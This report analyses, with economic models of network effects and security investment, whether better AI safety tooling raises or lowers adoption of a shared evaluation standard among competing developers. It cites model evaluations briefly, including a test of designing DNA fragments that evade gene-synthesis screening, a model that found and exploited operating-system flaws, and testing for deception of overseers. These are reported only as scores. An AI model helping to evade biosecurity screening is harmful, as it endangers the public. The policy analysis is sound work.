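# Can better safety tools reduce uptake of a shared AI evaluation standard? Tipping and adoption among competing developers

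## What a shared evaluation standard is and what it means to adopt one

A shared evaluation standard is an agreed method that several developers use to test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour and report the results. The companies that build the most capable models compete for the same customers, and for now they largely decide for themselves what to test and publish. A common standard would let outsiders compare their results. A developer that isn't legally required to adopt the standard will do so only if adoption is in its interest, which depends partly on how many others have adopted it.

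Economists have modelled choices of this kind since the 1980s, mostly for products such as telephones, software and video recorders. In network models, adoption can accelerate once enough users have joined, or collapse if too few do. In a separate family of models, about investment in security, a better technology can surprisingly end up with fewer adopters. Both results bear on whether better tools for testing AI models will lead more or fewer developers to follow a shared standard.

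### From a test to a release decision

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems and the organisations that run them. A safety evaluation is a narrower kind that tests for abilities or behaviour that could cause serious harm, such as skill at breaking into computers or a tendency to deceive the people in charge.

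Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September 2026 with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, provides a recent example. One test was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of multiple-choice virology questions that include images. Human experts averaged 0.221, and Anthropic treats any score at or above that level as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58.

That number was not decisive on its own. On two longer tasks that required planning how to acquire a pathogen from start to finish, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 against a benchmark of 0.80. On a test of designing DNA fragments that get past gene-synthesis companies' checks, it met all the criteria for only one pathogen in ten. Specialists also worked with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which indicates that the model saves an expert meaningful time.

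Anthropic then compared this evidence with two thresholds in its safety policy. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new weapon. The company found it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 reaches CB-1, and treated it as having done so, as it had with earlier models. It judged that the model does not reach CB-2, citing its weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement.

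Based on those judgements, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5.1 was for everyone and had safeguards that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards and was only for vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the models that followed in November.

Developers can also base decisions on test results when no threshold applies. In April 2026 Anthropic found that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems without human help. The company gave the model to a few partners for defensive work and withheld it from general sale, though its policy did not require this.

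### Five things developers can share

This example has five parts: the test questions, the software that runs them, the format of the report, the threshold that triggers action, and the outside auditor who checks the work. Developers can agree on any one of these without agreeing on the rest.

Test questions are probably the easiest to share. The VCT came from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety, not from Anthropic, and such a test isn't tied to any one company. Running someone else's questions commits a developer to very little, since it can keep a bad score private. The main reason to refuse is that widely circulated questions can leak into training data, after which a high score may reflect memory more than ability.

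Sharing the software is a further step, and the VCT shows why it matters. Anthropic recently updated its version of the test so that newer models could use their settings for extended reasoning. With the new software, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not regard these shifts as meaningful for CB-1, and that seems right because every score is more than double the expert average. But the choice of software could decide how a customer ranks two competitors' models. A developer may still prefer its own software, because common software has to work with every participant's systems and may suit none of them well.

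Developers that adopt a common reporting format agree to be open about their evaluations, but not to run the same tests. Brundage and colleagues, for example, propose a standard structure for audit reports that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. A developer could fill in every heading with results from its own private tests. Readers would see what it had checked, but could not compare its scores with anyone else's.

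Thresholds are harder to share because they directly affect the decision to release a model. At present each company sets its own and can rewrite them. In April Anthropic defined CB-2 as the ability to "significantly help threat actors" build weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. It conceded that, on a very literal reading, many models already had this ability, and said it would probably revise the wording. By September the definition depended on whether a model could replace scarce experts. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the November model did not reach CB-2, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what score would have reached it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls such assessments "a function of vibes". A developer that accepted a common threshold would give up that room for judgement.

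Adopting a shared standard might also carry legal risk. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that if competitors agree to pause development whenever a model fails a test, a US court could treat the agreement as a restriction of output, which antitrust law ordinarily prohibits outright. An agreement that covers only how to measure models looks much safer legally.

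The last part is the auditor. Brundage and colleagues distinguish an audit from a test. They define an audit as a systematic examination by a qualified party, who gives assurance that a company's claims are accurate or that it meets a standard. Developers already use looser outside checks without a common standard. Anthropic ran most of the Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house and brought in external evaluators for some, and reviewers at MCNAIR have since urged the company to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and to conduct independent risk assessments. Brundage and colleagues note that when developers give outsiders access to confidential information, they usually do it through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, but each used its own internal evaluations rather than a common test. *Six AI Companies Sign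 White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six companies signed an accord in September 2026, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives 31 December as the date by which they are to hire auditors.

In this report, a developer adopts a shared standard when it runs the agreed tests and reports the results in the agreed form. A standard may also include common software, a threshold or an auditor, each of which makes it more informative but more burdensome to follow. Uptake is the number or share of developers that follow the standard in practice, which excludes any company that has signed a statement of support but changed nothing.

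### The standard and the tools

Safety tooling means the software, test sets and automated graders that developers use to run safety evaluations, whether or not a shared standard prescribes them. A standard is an agreement among developers, and a developer can have excellent tooling without joining one.

A standard is easy to confuse with an evaluation tool when it names a particular test set or program. Suppose someone builds an automated grader that marks long answers about virology as reliably as a specialist and at a fraction of the price. The grader makes it cheaper to follow a standard that requires such marking, but it also makes private testing cheaper. Economists call what a developer gets by not adopting the standard its *outside option*, which for a large AI company is mostly its own in-house evaluations. Because the grader improves both adoption and the outside option, its existence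 alone doesn't show whether uptake will rise or fall.

Uptake of a standard can fall without safety falling. A developer might leave because its own tests have become more thorough than the shared ones. Its models could then be safer than before, though customers and regulators would find that harder to check. Uptake can also rise while safety falls, if every company adopts a weak test and does no further testing.

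### What adoption brings and what it costs

Brundage and colleagues give several reasons for a developer to want outside scrutiny. It can catch faults before they turn into expensive incidents, win over hesitant business customers and government agencies, supply evidence in court, and set a product apart when buyers compare bids. Auditors who work with several companies can also spread good practice among them. Felstead's reasons for collaboration include comparable results, less duplicated work, and pooled computing power that helps smaller labs test properly.

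But adopting a standard takes staff time and computing power, exposes confidential details and may delay a launch. Auditing costs more at higher levels of assurance, because the auditor takes less on trust and checks more directly. Brundage and colleagues also warn that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones bear burdens that their rivals avoid. Felstead adds that antitrust concerns can deter companies even where those concerns have little legal basis. Anthropic has asked US regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law permits.

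Economically, the size of each item matters less than how it changes as other developers join. The right-hand column below is based on reasoning, not measurement.

| Gain or cost to the adopter | As more rivals adopt |
|---|---|
| Comparable results | Gain grows; a lone adopter's score has nothing beside it |
| Shared cost of building and maintaining tests | Gain grows; more developers split the bill |
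| Credibility with customers and regulators | Gain grows as outsiders learn to read the results |
| An edge over rivals in bids for contracts | Gain shrinks; a credential that everyone holds distinguishes nobody |
| Early warning of faults in its own model | Little change |
| Staff time, computing power and delay | Little change |
| Exposure of confidential details | Little change |
| Handicap against rivals that skip the work | Cost shrinks |
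| Antitrust risk | Cost may grow, especially if the standard includes a common threshold |

Most of the changes make adopting the standard more attractive when many others have adopted it, but some make it less attractive. For example, a company that adopts mainly to stand out in government procurement has less reason to do so once its competitors hold the same certificate.

### The economic terms

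A *network externality* is the effect of one user's adoption on the value that others get from the same technology. Each new telephone subscriber, for instance, gives every existing subscriber one more person to call.

An *equilibrium* is a level of adoption at which no developer wants to change its choice, given what the others do. If six developers all ignore a standard and none would gain by following it alone, zero adoption is an equilibrium, even if all six would be better off following it together.

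Adoption decisions are *strategic complements* when one developer's adoption makes others more willing to adopt. For example, a lab whose rivals all publish comparable scores may find it awkward to explain to customers why it has none. Adoption decisions are *strategic substitutes* when one developer's adoption makes others less willing to adopt, because they can free-ride. If one lab pays for thorough testing and publishes the weaknesses it finds, a competitor can fix the same weaknesses in its own model without adopting the standard.

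A developer's incentive to adopt the standard depends on the difference between what it gets by adopting and what it gets by staying out. A benefit that reaches adopters and non-adopters equally doesn't change that difference. For example, if widespread testing prevents a disaster that would have turned the public against the whole industry, every developer gains, including those that never ran a test.

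The effect of better tools on uptake can be broken into smaller questions. Is there a *critical mass*, the smallest number of adopters from which adoption grows by itself instead of shrinking? If there is, adoption can tip, meaning that it can spread to nearly everyone or fall to zero. Does a better tool raise or lower uptake, given that it may also improve the outside option? Do the network models' assumptions about compatibility, that is, about whether readers of one test result can benefit from another, hold for AI evaluations? What can we learn from existing standards? What can anyone who wants more developers to take part do?

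## Finding the critical mass

A developer that would benefit from others adopting a standard has to make its own choice before it knows how many will. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) models this problem in a market with competing firms. Buyers first form an expectation of how many people will use each product. The firms then decide how much to sell, and each buyer compares the price with what the product would be worth in a network of the expected size. An outcome counts as an equilibrium only if the expectation proves correct. For example, if everyone expects two adopters, the outcome is an equilibrium if exactly two then find adoption worthwhile, but not if four do.

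Several expectations can be self-fulfilling in the same market. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the field, Farrell and Klemperer (2001) point out that nobody adopting a product and everyone adopting it may both be equilibria. Which of these happens depends on what people expect of each other, and perhaps on details that a simple model leaves out.

### A service that is useless alone

Jeffrey Rohlfs, an economist at Bell Laboratories, worked out the idea of a critical mass in 1974 while thinking about how to launch a video communications service, which is worth nothing to a subscriber who has nobody to call. *Jeffrey Rohlfs’ 1974 Model of Facebook* (Schmalensee, 2011) explains the simplest version of Rohlfs's model. Let *f* be the fraction of the population that subscribes. A person values the service at *w* × *f*, where *w* differs from person to person, and subscribes if this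 value is at least the price *p*. If *w* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the fraction of people who want to subscribe is 1 − *p*/*f*, or zero if *p* is greater than *f*.

In equilibrium the fraction who want to subscribe equals the fraction who do, so *f* = 1 − *p*/*f*, which gives *f* = (1 ± √(1 − 4*p*))/2. At a price of 0.16 the solutions are 0.2 and 0.8, and zero is also an equilibrium. If 25% of the population has subscribed, 36% want the service. Once they have it, 56% want it, and the total climbs towards 80%. If only 18% have subscribed, just 11% want to remain, and once the others leave, nobody does. The critical mass is therefore 20%. Adoption would stay at exactly that level if undisturbed, but a small increase would send it to 80% and a small decrease would send it to zero.

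Above a price of 0.25, the square root has no real value and the only solution left is zero subscribers, even though three quarters of the population would pay more than 0.25 if everyone subscribed. The remaining quarter would leave, which would make the service less useful to everyone else, and more people would leave until none remained.

### Six developers

The same reasoning applies to a handful of companies. Suppose six AI developers are considering a shared evaluation standard, and following it would impose burdens of 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 on them respectively, in a unit that combines staff time, computing power and delay. Let *v* be the quality of the standard, measured as the benefit each adopter gets per adopter. A developer adopts if *v* times the number of adopters it expects is at least as large as its burden. The table gives the number of developers that would adopt under each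 expectation, with the self-fulfilling expectations in bold.

| Expected adopters | Would adopt if *v* = 1 | Would adopt if *v* = 2 | Would adopt if *v* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | **0** | **0** |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| 2 | 0 | **2** | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | **6** | **6** |

With *v* = 1, adoption falls to zero even if all six developers expect full adoption. Each then expects a benefit of 6, which covers the costs of only four of them. If they expect four adopters, only two adopt, and if they expect two, none do. With *v* = 2, there are three equilibria, at 0, 2 and 6 adopters. If developers expect three adopters, four adopt, and if they expect four, all six do, so the critical mass is three. With *v* = 3, the equilibria are 0, 1 and 6, and the critical mass is two.

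One can build such a table without knowing *v* or the costs by asking each developer for the smallest number of adopters, itself included, at which it would join. With *v* = 2, the truthful answers are 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4. Counting the answers at or below each possible total gives the middle column. Truthful answers are hard to get, because a developer that hopes for concessions has a reason to name a high number.

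The example simplifies by assuming that all six developers work from the same forecast of the total number of adopters, as buyers do in Katz and Shapiro's model. No single buyer in that model can noticeably change the total, but one developer out of six can. A developer may also count only the *other* adopters, because comparing its own scores with themselves is no use. If each developer counts this way, the equilibria at 1 and 2 disappear, and only 0 and 6 remain for both higher values of *v*.

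The order in which companies act can then decide the outcome. Take *v* = 2 and suppose the three developers with the lowest costs have adopted. The one with a cost of 5 gets a benefit of 4 from its two fellow adopters, so it wants to leave. The one with a cost of 6 would get a benefit of 6 from the three adopters, so it is willing to join. If it joins first, the others stay and the last two follow, but if the developer with a cost of 5 leaves first, everyone else eventually drops the standard too. Rohlfs noticed the same thing about his subscribers. As Schmalensee reports, it may be critical whether willing newcomers join before unhappy users drop out.

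Which developers adopt can also matter. Rohlfs considered four people, of whom the first two want to talk only to each other, and likewise the last two. At a low enough price there are four equilibria: nobody subscribes, either pair does, or all four do. Either pair is a critical mass, but two people from different pairs are not, because neither can reach the person they want to talk to. Developers that bid for the same government contracts may resemble one of these pairs, since their buyers want to compare their scores and care little about anyone else's. Someone trying to launch a standard might then need only two companies, even if the critical mass estimated for the whole industry were much larger.

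### When adoption starts by itself

A critical mass exists only if too few developers would adopt the standard on their own to set off wider adoption. Katz and Shapiro's model has no tipping when all products are compatible, but this assumption is easy to overlook because the model is famous for tipping.

In their model, a buyer will pay *r* + *v*(*y*) for a product whose network has expected size *y*. Here *r* is what the product is worth to that buyer with no network, and *v*(*y*) is the extra value that the network adds, which rises with size but by less and less. The highest value of *r*, after subtracting production costs, is a positive number *A*. Some people would therefore buy the product even if nobody else had it. When the products of all *n* firms are compatible, everyone belongs to one network, and total sales *z* must satisfy

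*z* = (*n*/(*n* + 1)) × (*A* + *v*(*z*)).

The right-hand side starts above zero and flattens out, so it crosses the rising line *z* only once, giving a single equilibrium above zero.

Multiple equilibria appear when the products are incompatible and each firm has its own network. A firm can then dominate simply because buyers expect it to. Suppose there are two firms, *A* is 3 and *v*(*y*) is 2√*y*. In one equilibrium, each firm sells about 1.9 units. In another, one firm sells 3.3 and its rival sells nothing, because a rival with no network couldn't charge a price that covered its costs with 3.3 units already on the market. If the two products were compatible, the only equilibrium would have total sales of about 5.0, more than in either case above. Katz and Shapiro prove that full compatibility always leads to higher total sales than partial compatibility or none, provided it doesn't raise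 the cost of producing each unit.

Tipping in this model is therefore a contest between rival networks, whereas Rohlfs's tipping is about whether a single network gets started. A shared evaluation standard could face either problem, but the start-up problem comes first, and it depends on what a lone adopter would gain. In the earlier example of six developers with *v* = 1, adoption was hopeless. If each adopter also gets a benefit of 3.5 that doesn't depend on anyone else, the developer with a cost of 3 adopts alone. Its adoption makes the standard worth 4.5 to the next developer, which has a cost of 4, and so on until all six have joined. This is the only equilibrium, and reaching it requires no coordination.

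That extra 3.5 can't include the early warning of dangerous abilities that a company like Anthropic already gets from its in-house evaluations. The largest developers may therefore gain close to nothing from adopting alone, which makes them more like Rohlfs's telephone users than Katz and Shapiro's buyers. A smaller developer with no serious tests of its own would gain more from adopting first, but it would bring less credibility to the standard. The companies easiest to recruit may therefore not be the ones that attract others.

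### What a better standard does

In the table, raising *v* from 2 to 3 reduces the critical mass from three adopters to two. The highest equilibrium stays at six because it already includes every developer. Raising *v* from 1 to 2 lifts the highest equilibrium from zero to six. Neither improvement reduces the number of developers that can sustain the standard together.

The middle equilibrium is the dividing line between collapse and growth, not a level at which adoption would settle. Its fall from 2 to 1 as quality rises therefore makes success easier, although someone looking only at that number could conclude the opposite. Rohlfs's formula has the same feature. If the price drops from 0.16 to 0.09, which has the same effect as raising everyone's valuation by 78%, the middle equilibrium falls from 20% to 10% and the upper one rises from 80% to 90%.

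This result holds beyond the particular costs in the example, provided two conditions are met. First, the improvement must make adoption more attractive to every developer relative to staying out, however many others adopt. Second, adoption decisions must be strategic complements, meaning that one developer's adoption never makes another less willing to adopt. Under these conditions, every developer that adopted in the highest equilibrium before the improvement still wants to, because its own gain has grown and none of the other adopters has a reason to leave. Some of the remaining developers may now want to join, and their joining can't make anyone else less willing. The highest equilibrium therefore either rises or stays the same. Similarly, from any starting number at which adoption used to grow, at least as many developers as before are now willing to adopt, so the critical mass either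 falls or stays the same.

Katz and Shapiro's work contains nothing that contradicts this, though two results in the 1985 paper look as if they might. In the first, several incompatible firms are active, and some, but not all, of them make their products compatible. Total sales can then fall because buyers may switch to expecting a firm outside the group to dominate, in which case every other firm shuts down. That outcome was already an equilibrium before the group formed, and only buyers' expectations have changed. In the second, compatibility raises the cost of producing each unit, and total sales fall if the increase is large enough compared with the network benefit. This isn't a contradiction because the product has become more expensive to make, not simply better.

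*Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities* (Katz and Shapiro, 1986) shows that an inferior technology can win a contest between two technologies if it has an owner willing to invest in promoting it and its rival has none. The better technology then loses users because of that promotion, not because of its higher quality.

The partial-compatibility case suggests that a new version of a standard could be better in every respect and still lose users if its release made companies doubt that the others would move with them. The argument about higher quality doesn't rule this out, because it concerns which levels of adoption can sustain themselves, not which level developers will expect. The finding that better technology can lower adoption even without such doubts comes from models of security investment, which don't meet the two conditions above.

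### From possible to likely

If zero and six are both equilibria, it would help to know which is more likely to last. Dong and Wu (2026), in *Building a Sovereign Benchmark*, study this question for government bonds. Banks and dealers can use a bond as collateral and for settling trades, but each has to keep up the systems to do so, and the effort pays only if others use the same bond. An institution with cost *c* adopts if *b* × *A* exceeds *c*, where *A* is the share of institutions that have adopted and *b* is the quality of the bond as a common reference. If *F*(*c*) is the share of institutions with costs below *c*, an equilibrium is a solution of

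*A* = *F*(*bA*).

Zero adoption is always an equilibrium. In any other, if the highest cost among adopters is *c*, the adopting share is *F*(*c*), and the adopter with that cost just breaks even when *b* × *F*(*c*) = *c*. The quality *b* needed to support that network is therefore *c*/*F*(*c*). The lowest value of this ratio is the *existence threshold*. No network can sustain itself at a quality below the threshold. Above it there are exactly two positive equilibria, and the smaller is the critical mass. Dong and Wu credit Rohlfs with the same logic.

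Their new result concerns the long run. In their model, each institution reconsiders its choice at random moments and usually picks the more profitable option, but sometimes picks the other. Mistakes that lose more profit are rarer. Given enough time, these mistakes will occasionally move the whole group from one equilibrium to another. When mistakes are rare and the population is large, the group spends almost all its time at the equilibrium with the highest *potential*, which is a running total of members' private gains and losses as they join one by one.

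The six developers show how this works. Let each count only the other adopters, and let them join in order of cost.

| Cost of the developer joining | Its gain on joining if *v* = 2 | Its gain on joining if *v* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | −3 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 |
| 5 | −1 | +1 |
| 6 | 0 | +3 |
| 7 | +1 | +5 |
| 8 | +2 | +7 |
| Total | −3 | +12 |

With *v* = 2, universal adoption is an equilibrium, because the last developer to join gains 2 and nobody then wants to leave. But the early joiners lose more than the late joiners gain, so the total is negative. Zero adoption has a higher total, zero, so the group will spend most of its time there in the long run. With *v* = 3, universal adoption has the higher total. Universal adoption becomes possible once *v* reaches 1.6, when the benefit from five fellow adopters equals a cost of 8. It becomes the long-run outcome only when *v* passes 2.2, nearly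 40% above that level.

Dong and Wu prove that in a large population this *selection threshold* is strictly between one and two times the existence threshold, provided that costs cluster around a single peak and very few institutions have costs near zero. The lower bound holds because, at the existence threshold, the final member only breaks even and every smaller network offers its next member less than that member's cost, so the running total is negative. The upper bound holds because members of a network that grows from nothing get, on average, half its final benefit at the moment they join. Doubling quality from the existence threshold raises that average to what the final member got before, which was just enough to cover the highest cost in the group. Everyone else has lower costs, so the total is positive. The gap between the thresholds can be much smaller than the bounds allow. If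 *F*(*c*) is *c*²/(1 + *c*²), for example, the thresholds are 2 and about 2.18.

The expected wait for a chance shift between equilibria grows exponentially with the size of the population, so in a market with thousands of institutions, history may determine the outcome over any practical timescale. With six companies, two or three unexpected decisions can be enough to cause a shift, which makes the selection threshold more relevant to AI developers than to bond dealers. However, a few large companies that watch each other closely are unlikely to behave like the independent, somewhat erratic institutions in the model, and a different pattern of mistakes could select a different outcome. A more reliable conclusion is that a standard is fragile when it is only just good enough to survive once everyone uses it, and much safer when it is comfortably past that point.

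Dong and Wu also find that some networks are worth having but can't exist without support. In the six-developer example, take *v* = 1.5. If all six adopted, each would get 7.5, for a total benefit of 45 against total costs of 33. But the developer with a cost of 8 would lose money and leave. The next would then get 6 for a cost of 7 and leave too, and so on until nobody remained. An adopter ignores the benefit it creates for the others, so the developers can fail to sustain a standard that would make them better off as a group. Payments from the gainers to the losers could solve this problem. When quality is above the existence threshold, a temporary subsidy can carry adoption past the critical mass, so permanent support is unnecessary.

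### Leaving an old standard

So far we have compared adopting the standard with using none, but developers may already share a standard when a better one appears. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner's *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) shows that companies may stay with an old standard even though all of them would prefer the new one, because none is sure that the others will follow if it moves first. This inertia disappears if the companies know each other's preferences and choose in turn, since the first can be confident that the rest will gain by following. Their *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) shows that a technology's existing users can lock in later arrivals, who want to be compatible with them.

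*State-Robust Nash Predictions in Population Games* (Sun and Guo, 2026) gives an exact condition for such lock-in. In its model, a population chooses among several standards, each with its own quality *q*. The payoff from using a standard is *q* + *λx*, where *x* is the share of the population that uses it and *λ* is the strength of the network effect. If everyone uses an inferior standard, a user who stays gets *q* + *λ*, while one who switches alone to the best standard gets only that standard's quality, *q*\*. The inferior standard therefore survives if *λ* > *q*\* − *q*, meaning that the network advantage is greater than the quality gap.

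For example, suppose a new standard has quality 5 and the established one has quality 3. If *λ* is 1, users will leave the old standard, because even with every user it offers only 4, while the new one offers 5 with none. If *λ* is 3, the old standard offers 6 when everyone uses it, so nobody wants to switch alone. The new standard then needs a critical mass of one sixth of the population, at which point the two are equally attractive. Beyond that, everyone else wants to switch too. In general, the share required is (*λ* − *g*)/(2*λ*), where *g* is the quality gap. With *λ* still at 3, improving the new standard from 5 to 5.5 lowers the share from one sixth to one twelfth, and once the gap reaches 3 there is no lock-in.

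Sun and Guo test whether a pattern of adoption would still make sense if the reported shares were slightly wrong. Complete adoption of one standard passes if it meets the condition above. A mixture of two standards fails unless they are effectively the same to their users, in which case any mixture can persist. Otherwise, the mixture requires users to be exactly indifferent between the standards, and any small error would make them all prefer the same one. Sun and Guo don't try to predict which of the surviving standards a population will end up with. That depends on history and other factors outside their test.

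Everyone in this model uses some standard, so lock-in affects which one they use but not total uptake. If few AI developers adopt a better test, the reason may be that they already share an older one. They would still be evaluating their models, but with a worse test. If they have no common standard to begin with, Sun and Guo's condition doesn't apply and they face the start-up problem.

### Do real markets tip?

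Many real contests have no single winner, and some winners later lose their lead. Schmalensee points to MySpace, which had an early lead among social networks and presumably every advantage of network effects, yet Facebook almost totally eclipsed it. He had software for two rival video-calling services on his computer and saw no reason to care which would become more popular. He also described Apple, Google, Microsoft and RIM, the maker of the BlackBerry, as competing vigorously in smartphones. He argued that much of the economics written since the 1980s had focused on durable purchases, such as VHS or Betamax video recorders, where a mistake is expensive to undo. Lock-in is much less likely when people can switch easily or use several networks at once.

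These examples are stronger evidence against the crude prediction that network effects always produce a lasting monopoly than against the models themselves. Katz and Shapiro found some equilibria in which one firm dominates and others in which all the incompatible firms remain active. Several networks can also coexist if their users form separate groups, as in Rohlfs's example of two pairs. Facebook's success fits Rohlfs's account of how networks start up rather well. It launched in universities, where the people who most wanted to reach each other were already together, so it could pass a small critical mass in one place before moving to the next.

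It is also hard to tell from market shares alone whether network effects have made a market more concentrated. A company may dominate because its product is better, and two companies may share a market that would have had five without network effects. The smartphone market, for example, narrowed from Schmalensee's four contenders to two, without producing a single winner. *Tipping and Concentration in Markets with Indirect Network Effects* (Dubé, Hitsch and Chintagunta, 2010) defines tipping as the difference between a market's expected concentration and the concentration expected in the same market without network effects. Nobody can observe the second quantity, so the paper estimates a model of the 1990s video game console market, in which players want the console with the most games and game makers want the console with the most players. It finds that network effects made that market substantially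 more concentrated. The estimate depends on how accurate the model is, but it shows why the survival of a second or third competitor isn't enough to rule tipping out.

Evaluation standards look more like Schmalensee's examples than like video recorders. A developer tests each new model afresh, so it can reconsider its choice of standard with every release. It can also run two sets of tests, though this takes more computing power and staff time. One poor standard therefore seems less likely to dominate permanently than the history of video recorders might suggest.

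But easy switching doesn't remove the need for a critical mass. Rohlfs assumed that subscribers could leave whenever they liked, and his service still collapsed if it started with too few. Dong and Wu's institutions face no separate switching cost either. Easy exit makes a standard easier to try, but also easier to abandon when other developers are slow to follow.

Evidence from product markets is also limited because it comes mostly from contests between products that had already attracted users. Networks that never reached critical mass leave few sales figures. Studies of famous standards wars therefore show more about how rivals divide a market than about how often a single standard fails to get started. That failure is the more pressing risk when most developers still rely on their own tests.

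## Working out whether a better tool raises or lowers adoption

A fax machine benefits only people who own one, but antivirus software also benefits people who don't have it, because a computer that stays clean can't infect theirs. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) uses this contrast to explain why security doesn't behave like an ordinary network product. When one more person adopts protection, adopters and non-adopters both become safer, so it isn't obvious whether adopting has become more or less attractive.

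Models of security investment deal mostly with computer viruses and vaccines. Each person or company either pays a fixed cost for protection or goes without. In these models, adopting means using the tool itself, not following a shared standard.

### Two linked companies

Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal worked out the simplest case, with two agents, in 2003. Lelarge and Bolot restate it in *Network Externalities and the Deployment of Security Features and Protocols* (2008) before moving on to large networks. Suppose two companies have linked computer systems, and a breach costs the company that suffers it 100. An unprotected company has a 40% chance of a direct breach, meaning one that starts in its own system. Protection removes that risk. A direct breach at one company has a 50% chance of spreading to the other, unless the other has a tool that blocks the spread.

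If neither company has protection, each expects to lose 52, of which 40 comes from direct breaches and 12 from breaches that spread from its neighbour when it has had none of its own. A company's savings from adopting depend on its neighbour's choice and on whether protection is *strong* or *weak*. Weak protection reduces only the adopter's own direct risk, while strong protection also shields it from harm caused by others' failures.

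| Type of protection | Saving if the neighbour is unprotected | Saving if the neighbour is protected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 32 | 40 |
| Strong | 52 | 40 |

With weak protection, a company gains more from adopting if its neighbour has also adopted, because a breach can't then spread from the neighbour and undo the benefit of its own security. This makes the two decisions strategic complements. If adopting costs 35, there are two equilibria, one in which both companies adopt and one in which neither does. Both companies are better off when both adopt, because each pays 35 and loses nothing, whereas each expects to lose 52 if neither adopts.

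With strong protection, the companies' adoption decisions are strategic substitutes. At a cost of 45, a company wants to buy protection only if its neighbour hasn't, so exactly one company adopts and the other free-rides.

In this model, a better tool cannot reduce adoption when there are only two companies. A protected company never has a direct breach, so it could harm the other only by passing on a breach from a third company. Adoption can fall only in a longer chain of companies, where a better tool stops adopters from receiving a breach from one company and passing it to another.

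### A network of many agents

Lelarge and Bolot (2008), in *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks*, model such chains in a very large network with random links. In the example they plot, an unprotected agent has a 1% chance of a direct loss and a protected agent has none. Agents have ten neighbours on average. A neighbour that has suffered a loss passes it to an unprotected agent with probability 0.5 and to a protected agent with probability *q*, which is lower for a better tool.

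Let *h* be the average probability of loss across all agents. An unprotected agent then has, on average, 10 × 0.5 × *h* = 5*h* neighbours that would infect it. The actual number varies at random around this average, following a Poisson distribution, and the chance that it is zero is exp(−5*h*), where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*. The agent must also avoid a direct loss, so its total probability of loss is

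1 − 0.99 exp(−5*h*).

For a protected agent, which faces no direct risk, the probability is

1 − exp(−10*qh*).

These formulas treat the neighbours' losses as independent. This approximation becomes accurate as the network grows, because short loops of links are rare in a large, sparse random network.

An agent invests if protection costs less than the expected loss it avoids. Measured as a fraction of the possible loss, the saving is the difference between the two probabilities:

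exp(−10*qh*) − 0.99 exp(−5*h*).

Lelarge and Bolot's general model also covers risk-averse agents, who would pay extra for certainty, but their example leaves out risk aversion and gives every agent the same cost and the same possible loss. As in Katz and Shapiro's model, agents' expectations must prove correct, so the number of agents that invest must produce the level of risk they expected when they decided.

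The two extreme values of *q* reproduce the two-company results. When *q* is 0, protection is strong, and the saving is the risk that an unprotected agent faces. Every new adopter lowers that risk and gives others less reason to adopt, so there is only one equilibrium. If everyone had protection, each agent would be paying to avoid a 1% chance of direct loss, so some agents free-ride in equilibrium if protection costs more than 1% of the loss.

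When *q* is 0.5, protection is weak, and the saving is 0.01 × exp(−5*h*), which grows as the network becomes safer. If nobody has adopted, 99.3% of agents suffer a loss, and a lone adopter reduces its expected loss by less than 0.01 percentage points, because its neighbours will almost certainly infect it anyway. If everyone has adopted, protection saves each agent 1% of the loss. If protection costs an amount between these two savings, universal adoption and zero adoption are both equilibria, and Lelarge and Bolot prove that the agents are better off with universal adoption. Weak protection therefore has the same start-up problem as Rohlfs's video service.

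### Improving the tool

Now suppose that protection costs half the possible loss, and that the tool gradually improves while its price stays the same. An equilibrium in which some agents adopt and others don't requires a saving of exactly 0.5, since otherwise they would all prefer the same choice:

exp(−10*qh*) − 0.99 exp(−5*h*) = 0.5.

Once this equation has given *h*, the share of adopters follows. The average risk equals an unprotected agent's risk minus 0.5 for each agent that has protection, so the share is

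(1 − 0.99 exp(−5*h*) − *h*)/0.5.

At *q* = 0.1, for example, the first equation has two solutions, *h* = 0.598 and *h* = 0.258, which correspond to adoption by 70% and 94% of agents. Zero adoption is a third equilibrium, because a lone adopter would save only 0.36. The table repeats the calculation for other tools. Its last two columns describe the equilibrium with the most adopters. The total cost includes expected losses and spending on protection.

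| *q* | Equilibrium adoption | Average probability of loss | Average total cost, as a fraction of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.993 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0, 70% or 94% | 0.258 | 0.73 |
| 0.08 | 0, 31% or 89% | 0.211 | 0.66 |
| 0.05 | 82% | 0.173 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 73% | 0.137 | 0.50 |

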